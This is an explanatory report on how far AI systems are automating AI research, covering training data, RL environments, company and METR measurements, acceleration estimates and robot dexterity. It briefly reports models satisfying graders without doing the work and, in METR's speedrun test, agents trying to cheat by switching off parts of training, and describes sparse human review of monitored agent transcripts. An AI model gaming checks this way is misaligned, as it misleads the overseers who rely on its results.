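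Quality is a bigger problem than price. Models find ways to satisfy a grader without doing the work, for example by looking up the fix in a later version of the same program. Developers may have to revise a grader many times before it is reliable. They also have to make sure that the experts they hire are not asking an AI to write the tasks. Building environments also takes a lot of labour. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a supplier claims that its experts spent 2.5 million hours on this in one quarter, equivalent to nearly 5,000 people working full time.

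AI could take over much of this work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help design future environments, which would make this kind of data much easier to expand than human text. The hard part would be writing graders that the next, more capable model could not fool. If AI can do that, a company can make its own data for checkable tasks without depending on hired experts.

### Better data or better algorithms

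Forecasters often divide AI progress into growing compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of this "algorithmic progress" is better data. Millidge compares two openly released models, Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3. Their designs are nearly identical, but Qwen3 performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to its training data being larger and closer to what benchmarks test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on miscellaneous web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam questions.

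If Millidge is right, some recent progress came from paying experts to teach models one skill after another. Millidge sees this as a reason to expect slower progress towards general intelligence, because a system that needs so much coaching lacks an essential ability to learn. Millidge bases this argument mainly on experience in the field and admits it is "theoretically just vibes". To test it, Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

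*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment of this kind, using public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. But the largest runs used millions of times less compute than GPT-4 is estimated to have used, and small models probably benefit more from carefully chosen text because they have less capacity for anything else. Multiplied together, the two gains would also give a 44-fold reduction, but the newest design and data together achieved only about 15-fold. The exact split between data and design is therefore doubtful, although the experiment supports Millidge's general point for small models.

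Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, seem to support the opposite view. They analysed about 230 models by how well they predicted text, and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months. Their main equation is, in simplified form,

error = A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the effective size of the model and D the effective amount of training text. "Effective" means that each year's better methods count as if they had made the model larger or the text longer. D can therefore grow even if nobody writes another word. Cunningham and colleagues cite this work for the claim that most algorithmic progress makes data go further, which would mean that data need not become a bottleneck.

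The two views are closer than they look, because the equation counts tokens without measuring their quality. If a company replaces spam with textbooks and the error falls, the improvement can register as more effective data, just as it would if a better algorithm had learned more from the spam. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, has since moved towards Millidge's view. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho writes that most software progress might come from better data, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

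The distinction affects how much automated researchers could achieve without outside help. They could test different selections of text in many small training runs, and might quickly find better ones. But Cunningham and colleagues think such filtering gives only a one-time boost. Progress that came from hiring experts would continue only if the company kept hiring them or found a substitute. Published estimates of r, the returns to research effort, could also be too high because they include improvements that the company partly bought from data suppliers.

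### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI companies will probably find substitutes for experts sooner in some fields than in others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which produce value in the rest of the economy but don't feed back into AI research.

In their model, let E be the percentage by which algorithmic discoveries speed up when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, after counting the help from narrow capabilities. Efficiency accelerates if E is above 1. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

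E + s > 1,

where s describes how the benefit to broad capabilities changes as efficiency rises. If the benefit shrinks, s is negative. For example, let E be 1.2 and s be −0.4. Each doubling of efficiency then makes efficiency grow 15% faster but broad capabilities grow 13% slower. After ten doublings, efficiency is growing four times as fast as at the start, and broad capabilities a quarter as fast. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured s for broad capabilities directly.

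Feedback can come much sooner on a change to a training program than on a new medical treatment. Suppose an agent can rewrite the program and find out in four hours whether it runs faster and trains an equally good model. In five years it could make about 11,000 attempts one after another, each building on the last, and other agents could work in parallel. If a treatment is meant to keep patients alive for five years, a single complete test takes all five years.

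The treatment's result is also harder to interpret. Some patients recover without help, so by the usual statistical standards it takes about 3,000 patients to distinguish a survival rate of 55% from one of 50%. Hospitals keep the records private, and clinical trials are expensive. A researcher could use a quicker sign of success, such as a shrinking tumour, but a drug can shrink tumours without helping patients live longer. Better AI might still need fewer attempts by choosing more promising treatments.

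AI research has slow feedback too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making models cheaper to run, which is easy to check, than with designing new architectures. Progress could therefore speed up at first, then slow once the parts AI improves more slowly hold back the rest.

### How use produces data

People's use of AI could supply some of the missing feedback. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which performing a task produces data that make machines better at it. Firms automate the task once machines become cheaper than workers, and data from one task can also help with similar ones. Machines may therefore improve quickly at a closely connected group of data-rich tasks, and only later at other tasks, once useful data reach them. AI research could easily belong to the first group, since AI companies can record most of their own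 work.

If data can pass between any two tasks through some chain of related tasks, machines eventually do almost everything. But with a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks left to people falls more and more slowly, following a power law. If that share halved between year 5 and year 10, the next halving would take until year 20 and the one after that until year 40. People keep the last tasks because they still cost less than machines, even where machines could do the work. The result is theoretical and comes with no estimate of how long any of this would take. It also depends heavily on capital staying fixed, since the same model produces explosive growth if firms keep adding capital.

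Chat products already work partly this way. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how developers logged millions of real conversations, selected useful examples and trained the next version on them. Businesses find this harder. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025), which analysed 495 pieces of feedback on an internal assistant at NVIDIA, reports that large-scale feedback was hard to collect and restricted by privacy rules. Conversations also provide little information about results unless someone records what happened afterwards. *RL-ADA* (2026) trains business chat agents on failed practice conversations, but leaves learning from real outcomes, such as whether a customer had to call back, to future work.

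Data can also go out of date. Farboodi and colleagues assume that it lasts for ever, whereas *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) assumes that a fixed share becomes obsolete each year as users ask for different things. If that share were 20% and use stayed constant, the useful stock would level off at five years' worth of new data.

Slow adoption can slow the improvement of AI itself. A hospital that doesn't use an AI system produces no record of the system's mistakes, so the system improves less, which gives the hospital another reason not to use it. The missing records matter much less if skills that AI practised elsewhere can help it learn medicine.

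### Whether skill passes to work that is hard to check

There is little direct evidence on how well training on mathematics and code transfers to other abilities. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well. Companies also pay for copies of spreadsheets and office software to use in training, which they would have little reason to do if mathematics and code taught the same skills. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples. Such an algorithm could greatly speed up progress in fields with slow feedback, even if the system that discovered it had no skill in those fields.

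A company could test for transfer by training several copies of one model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and none on fields such as medicine or business strategy. For a fair comparison, it would train other copies on ordinary text with the same amount of extra compute. All the copies would then answer questions whose outcomes became known only after the training data ended, such as which of two treatments kept patients alive longer or which business plan succeeded. Experts could also judge longer pieces of work without knowing which model produced them, although confident writing might sway them.

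It would be good evidence of transfer if accuracy rose steadily with the amount of training on mathematics and code, and rose less in the copies trained on extra text. A gain in the experts' ratings alone would be weaker evidence, because the models might only have become more persuasive. Skill would also probably be spreading without data from each field if the companies stopped paying for environments in new fields and their models kept getting better at predicting real outcomes there.

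## How much of AI research still needs people

Programs can check much of AI research. They can time code or measure a new model's errors within minutes or hours, and AI companies can train their models on the results. People still choose what to study next year, and there is no such check on that choice. Most of the evidence about which research still needs people comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure their own automation and publish figures that outsiders mostly can't verify. METR and a few academic researchers have run smaller tests, with less favorable results.

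### Writing code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's leaders have claimed 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

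Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer supervising it estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years, since nobody would have spent that long on them. Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, guessed in an earlier post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. The study of GitHub developers is consistent with this guess, since their code grew far more than their releases.

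As Claude writes more of the code at Anthropic, people spend more of their time checking it, and human review has become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

### Making code faster

Anthropic gives every new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speed-ups depend heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training.

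METR chose a much harder starting point, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the contest to measure an "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that amount, which includes people's time, the cost of running the agent and the computing for experiments.

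METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then let several AI models work alone, starting from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. METR could not distinguish the results of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 from random noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest so far.

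The contest's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable, but most of them only adjusted settings. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

The results of the two tests are compatible, because agents can greatly improve code that nobody has optimised but can add very little to code that experts have worked on for two years. A frontier company's main training code is probably closer to the second kind, because even a small inefficiency in it is very expensive. But the company also writes new code all the time, which is easy to improve at first.

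METR tested no model newer than Opus 4.8, so its result may already be out of date. Its estimate of human costs is also very uncertain. The contributors it interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends. If so, that model's expenditure horizon could be considerably higher.

### Finding faults

In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

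Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude counted a task as a success if Claude clearly completed it without needing correction. Staff chose the tasks, and they probably hold back some problems that they expect Claude to fail. But they may also hand over harder problems as the models improve, so the rise in the success rate could understate the models' progress.

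Standard tests give a less favourable picture. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in recent system cards (the reports companies publish with new models), AI generally beats people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but solves few complex debugging problems. One likely reason is that a program can time each attempt to make code faster, so the agent can measure its progress. Someone looking for the cause of a failed training run, however, may rule out ten explanations without learning whether they are any closer to the right one.

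### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure research taste on a small scale. It took 129 real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work before that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. The judge preferred the step from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the step from Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026.

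These figures come from moments when Anthropic already knew that the researcher had chosen badly. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models did better only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% rates held for all bad and good choices respectively, Mythos Preview would beat researchers on most decisions only if they chose badly at least two-thirds of the time, which is surely more often than they do.

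The improvement from 51% to 64% still matters because the researchers' choices stayed the same while the models got better. A model that is right in 64% of the bad moments could also be a useful adviser, if somebody can recognise those moments before knowing how the session ends. The test doesn't measure whether anyone can, because Anthropic chose the moments with hindsight.

These were also small decisions within an investigation that a person had already chosen. On larger decisions, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, which found that AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly relative to people's. But ideas that impress other researchers can still fail when tested.

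### Running a whole project

The best evidence that agents can run a project from start to finish comes from Anthropic, where they nearly solved a small AI safety problem. The question was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing.

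The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always tell how well they were doing. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in a normal week. A company would gladly accept the extra hours at about $22 an hour, but they suggest that the results came more from the amount of work and a clear target than from exceptional research ability.

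AI agents have done worse on projects without a clear target. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers by other researchers. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. This is only two cases, and the researchers may have favoured their own approach. Still, they knew the questions better than anyone else, and the programming was not the problem. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), by Trehan and Chopra, describes four other attempts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it found weaknesses in both taste and execution, so better judgment alone might not have rescued those projects.

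The systems that OpenAI likened to a research intern in *Research acceleration* also need help. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The systems can still be useful, but someone has to be available to help during the work.

### Setting priorities

Anthropic admits that Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue still has large gaps, but argues that they may matter less than people think. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people do the few per cent of the work that sets the direction and Claude does the rest, each person can direct far more research than before.

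This is plausible up to a point. Research output can grow a lot when people do only a few per cent of the tasks, but only if they can keep up with deciding which work to do next. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Someone who used to choose among five proposals may now have to choose among fifty, which makes good judgment about which ones are worthwhile scarcer.

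Anthropic's broadest measure of automation is its R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research (level 4, with a person supervising), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the research was at level 3 or above, but Claude did not reach level 5 in any area Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that level 5 would require Claude to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person.

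*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI did the work in each category, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the rating. Anthropic weights each category by the staff time spent on it.

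This method has two problems. The raters are versions of the system whose work they rate, and nobody has published a comparison with human raters. Weighting by staff time also gives too little weight to brief but important decisions. A director's ten-minute decision to cancel a project adds almost nothing to the index, though it might redirect fifty people for a year. The share of work that AI leads could therefore approach 100% while people still make nearly all the important choices.

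People also watch very little of what the agents do. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of them to a person. Supervision could slow research much more if the company required people to read even one in ten flagged transcripts.

### How much faster researchers work

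In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams to compare how much they produced with Mythos Preview to how much they would have produced without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Claude led less than 1% of the research in February, so if the median answer is even roughly right, nearly all of the gain came from work that a person was still closely directing.

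Reported gains are smaller in other surveys. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, AI made experienced software developers less productive. Models have improved so much since then that the trial is weak evidence about current ones, but it is a good reason to distrust answers of "four times" from people who have not timed themselves.

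Anthropic has relied on employees' survey answers for important decisions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. The claim depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy.

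Even if researchers really became four times as productive, AI progress would not be four times faster, because research also needs experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of around fortyfold, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. If each doubling of researchers' speed multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor, a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 30% on Anthropic's estimate and about 80% on Redwood Research's. The two organizations disagree far more about how productivity affects progress than the surveys disagree about productivity.

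### Whether the gains are large enough to sustain themselves

Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure in their estimate of whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(growth of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth of research effort) × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (rise in ECI per unit of efficiency) > 1.

They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the first quantity is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1. They take the third from how models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise with training compute, which is 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The second quantity must then be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

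Tripling efficiency raises the index by about seven points. In the past, companies had to triple their research effort to triple efficiency. A seven-point gain can therefore produce the next tripling by itself only if it has the same effect as tripling research effort, which requires a productivity gain of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

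To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI did little for engineers' productivity in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Spreading a fourfold uplift over 16 points gives ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. (The match is loose, because the employees were judging Mythos Preview.)

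The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues took the threefold annual gain from a 2024 study of how efficiently companies train language models. They also cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of tenfold a year, which covers everything that makes models better apart from compute. If efficiency grows tenfold and the other inputs stay the same, the arithmetic becomes

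1 ÷ (6.5 × ln 10 ÷ ln 3) ≈ 0.07.

The threshold falls to about 7%, so the estimated 9% is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The next table, also calculated from these inputs, shows both thresholds for different values of the uplift.

| Uplift over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Enough if efficiency triples each year (15%)? | Enough if it grows tenfold each year (7%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | No | No |
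| 2 times | 4% | No | No |
| 4 times | 9% | No | Yes |
| 12 times | 16% | Yes | Yes |

So acceleration already sustains itself if the fastest estimate of efficiency and the employees' own estimate of their uplift are both right, but there are good reasons to doubt that they both are. METR's survey would put the gain at 2% to 4% per point, well below either threshold. The fourfold figure also describes people's output, but research effort includes compute as well. If labour has a weight of one-third, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, quadrupling it raises research effort only about 1.6 times, or 3% per point. If research effort has also grown tenfold a year recently, which OpenAI's rapidly growing use of agents makes conceivable, the threshold goes back to 15%.

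The strongest counterargument is that 9% is an average over more than a year. If, hypothetically, uplift was twofold after the first 12 points and fourfold after all 16, the last four points would have added about 17% each, which is above both thresholds. No one has measured uplift often enough to say how quickly the gain per point is changing.

They also suggest estimating the gain without asking employees. If a company spends efficiently, the gain per point should roughly equal γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers and γ is how much one more ECI point is worth compared with running more copies. In older data, γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would barely be enough. To reach 7%, it would need to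 spend between a quarter and a half. Companies don't publish figures for S, though OpenAI's hundredfold increase shows it can change quickly.

### Measuring capability and running costs separately

Tadepalli, whose model requires returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency, also avoids surveys of employees. Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated the return on capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. The model assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none that is longer. In METR's set of tasks, long ones become rarer in a regular way, so that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The calculation, with growth rates in logarithms per year, is

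(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5.

In the numerator, 1.31 describes how quickly long tasks become rarer, 1.93 is the horizon's growth, and 0.46 is the share of that growth that comes from software. In the denominator, 0.61 is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and 0.86 is the growth of research staff. With unrounded inputs, Tadepalli gets 3.45, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

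AI gets about 2.5 times cheaper to run each year at a given level of performance, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. The return on efficiency is the ratio of these growth rates in natural logarithms, 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. That is only slightly above 1, and the 0.92 pools four estimates that range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The returns on capability and efficiency were both above 1 in 49% of the simulations. Only the return on capability was above 1 in 37%, only the return on efficiency in 7%, and neither in the other 7%.

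The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. It also treats AI with better research taste than any person as just a cheaper way to do the same task, which could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

The estimate is weakest in its use of task length. Choosing between two experiments may take a person five minutes, and by this measure AI mastered five-minute tasks long ago. Yet the models lost about 80% of the time to researchers who had chosen well. If the remaining human tasks are hard because they need judgment, rather than because they are long, the human share is shrinking more slowly than the time horizon implies.

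Anthropic's index allows a rough check. Between February and August 2026, the share of research that Claude did not lead fell from about 99% to 74%. Its natural logarithm therefore fell at a rate of about 0.6 a year, whereas Tadepalli's inputs imply about 2.5. If the slower rate is used and the other inputs are unchanged, the return on capability falls from 3.45 to about 0.8. Capability would then be the weaker of the two, and acceleration would not sustain itself. This arithmetic uses six months of data from one company, and automation may begin slowly and then speed up, but it shows that the result depends heavily on the assumption about task length.

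### What the companies could publish

*When AI Builds AI*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that this evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. These companies already hold much of the missing evidence.

The rate of algorithmic improvement would be the most valuable figure, because both calibrations depend on it. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast AI is getting cheaper to run would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself. A company could calculate this by recording how much compute successive models need to reach the same score on a fixed set of research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, and for efficiency gains measured at several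 model sizes, since some improvements help only large models.

They would like companies to report each year how much of their research spending goes to staff, experiments, inference and data. The share spent on inference would give S directly. Competitors could learn something from these figures, but a company could reveal less by publishing the shares without the totals, or by publishing them a year late.

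Productivity is harder to measure, and more surveys won't resolve the question. A company could randomly assign its researchers' projects to an older or a newer model and compare the results after several months. If the models were four ECI points apart and each point raised productivity by 15%, projects using the newer model would achieve about 1.8 times as much. A moderately large trial should be able to detect that difference. The company would need a better measure of progress than lines of code, such as how much each project reduced the compute needed to train a model. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest reporting what share of technical advances AI produced, which would show whether agents contribute important discoveries or mainly small adjustments, as in the speedrun.

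Anthropic could also publish the list of tasks behind its index and the rating for each one. Tadepalli could not use the index to estimate capability because the company released only the totals. Individual ratings would show whether the tasks people still do are long, rare or hard to judge. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'. The evaluators could rate a sample of the 378 categories and compare their ratings with Claude's.

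## Robots and physical work

Nearly all the research tasks that Anthropic and OpenAI measure are done on computers. If AI took over them all, people would still build the chip factories, wire the data centres and run the laboratories. Robots can take over that work only if they learn to handle objects, and they are much worse at this than language models are at mathematics.

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. The usual explanation for this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, is that evolution had millions of years to refine seeing and moving, and far less time to refine abstract reasoning. People use the older skills without effort and can't explain how, so programmers could never write them down as rules.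 Modern AI can learn from examples instead, and the internet supplied trillions of words for learning language. There is no similar record of how hands move or of the forces they feel and apply.

### Touch, friction and reliability

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes an experiment on their importance. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long, although she could still see her hand and feel the forces in her muscles. Most robots are less well equipped than she was with numb fingertips. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s.

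Small errors matter more when a robot handles objects than when it walks. A robot can learn to climb stairs or do a backflip in simulation because a slightly wrong model of the ground seldom ruins the movement. But a grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies with microscopic roughness, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

Errors also add up. If folding a shirt takes ten movements, each of which works 98% of the time, and the robot can't recover from a mistake, it folds only about 82% of the shirts. To fold 99% of them, it needs each movement to work 99.9% of the time. Some of a robot's mistakes, such as breaking a glass, also can't be undone, whereas a chatbot's user can ignore a bad sentence.

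### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to estimate how much data robots lack. He wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes in pictures. A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. A training set of 15 trillion tokens holds about 11 trillion words. Someone who read 240 words a minute without sleeping would read 126 million words a year and finish in about 90,000 years.

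The largest set of robot data that Goldberg knew of covered about one year. People had collected it by teleoperation, repeatedly steering a robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel while a computer recorded data from the cameras and motors. If people collected one year of data every year, robots would take 100,000 years to catch up.

It should take less time than that, as Goldberg expects, because the rate of collection can grow. Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*). If each robot worked eight hours a day and saved all its data, they would record about 7,300 years of data a year and close the gap in 14 years. The calculation also assumes that a robot needs as much experience as a chatbot needs text, and there is no good evidence for or against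 that.

The data's lack of variety is a more serious problem than the shortage of hours. A robot that welds the same joint all day records hours of nearly identical data. Goldberg proposes starting with jobs where only the objects vary, making the robots reliable with conventional engineering, and using their recordings to teach them similar jobs. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels, then used it to teach its machines to stack them. The machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps.

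### Brooks's case against learning from video

Companies justify humanoid robots by saying they will do any manual job as people do it now, so the robots need close to human dexterity. In 2025, Figure and Tesla planned to teach them this dexterity mainly with videos of people at work. Brooks thinks more data of this kind won't be enough, because video leaves out touch and force, which people depend on.

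Brooks also argues that learning from raw data has never worked as simply as its supporters claim. Speech recognition systems learned from sound that engineers had already split into frequency bands, using methods they developed to keep speech intelligible over telephone lines. Image recognition systems used networks modelled partly on the visual cortex. Engineers already knew how to capture the information people need from sound and images, but there is no established way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks therefore expects the first profitable use of a humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

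Brooks's point about history is weaker than his point about touch. Later image models dropped much of the built-in structure and did at least as well when they had enough data. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that sceptics once expected language models to fail because they had never seen or felt the things words refer to. Vision may likewise make up for touch in many tasks, but it cannot when a person reaches into a bag without looking and pulls out the right object, which is Brooks's example.

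Brooks has a separate objection to humanoids that walk. A robot twice as tall as another of the same shape weighs about eight times as much, and its motors make violent corrections when it loses its balance. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized one. However, this is only an objection to legs, and a robot on wheels could still do most factory work. (Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots.)

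### How a model turns pictures into movements

The best evidence against Brooks comes from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that makes software for other companies' robots. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that controls several kinds of robot. Google DeepMind develops similar models under the name Gemini Robotics.

Suppose someone tells a robot to fold a shirt. Up to four cameras show the present and the last few seconds, and sensors measure the positions of the robot's joints. One program breaks the job into smaller instructions, such as picking up the left sleeve. Another generates a picture of how the scene should look after the robot carries out the instruction. The main model takes in all of this. Most of that model is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, which had already learned from the web how words relate to pictures.

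A smaller network attached to the model then produces the movements. It starts from random numbers and corrects them in five rounds into a plan of 50 tiny movements, which lasts about a second on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, then the model plans again from new pictures. The model gets no data from touch sensors, and all the robots have simple two-fingered grippers.

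Ai and colleagues also found a way to use bad data. They labelled recordings with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and when the robot works they ask the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. To test this, they trained models on the best 30% of their laundry recordings and then on larger shares, up to all of them. The models kept improving as worse recordings were added with labels, but adding them without labels could make the models worse. The labels let the company learn from failed attempts and from its robots' own practice, including practice by earlier models improved through reinforcement learning.

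Human video can help train the program that draws the target pictures, which needs to learn only what a half-folded shirt looks like. The main model can work out the movements from robot data. This use isn't fully covered by Goldberg's objection that no one can recover exact finger movements from ordinary video, which makes YouTube's 35,000 years of it unreliable for teaching robots how to move. Variety in the training data also matters. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, the model did much worse at new tasks than when they removed a random fifth.

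### What robots did in tests

π0.7 made espresso, folded boxes and did laundry about as reliably as earlier models that Physical Intelligence had trained separately for each job. It also folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who had folded shirts by remote control on smaller robots but never on these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time on their first attempts. This is impressive as a transfer of skill from one machine to another, but people working with their own hands would almost never fail to fold a shirt.

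A test with an air fryer shows how far the model can go beyond its training. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's shorter account, reports that it found only two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from a public collection. The robot did part of the job after a few false starts when it was only told to load a sweet potato, and did much better when a person talked it through each step. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives success rates of 5% without guidance and 95% with it, and notes that robotics has no widely accepted benchmark for outsiders to check such claims against. The company then trained the instruction-writing program on the coaching, and the robot did about as well alone as it had with a coach.

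This result may matter more than the 95% figure, because coaching a robot by voice is far cheaper than teleoperating it. It suggests that the robot already had most of the physical skill but lacked a plan, and language models are good at planning.

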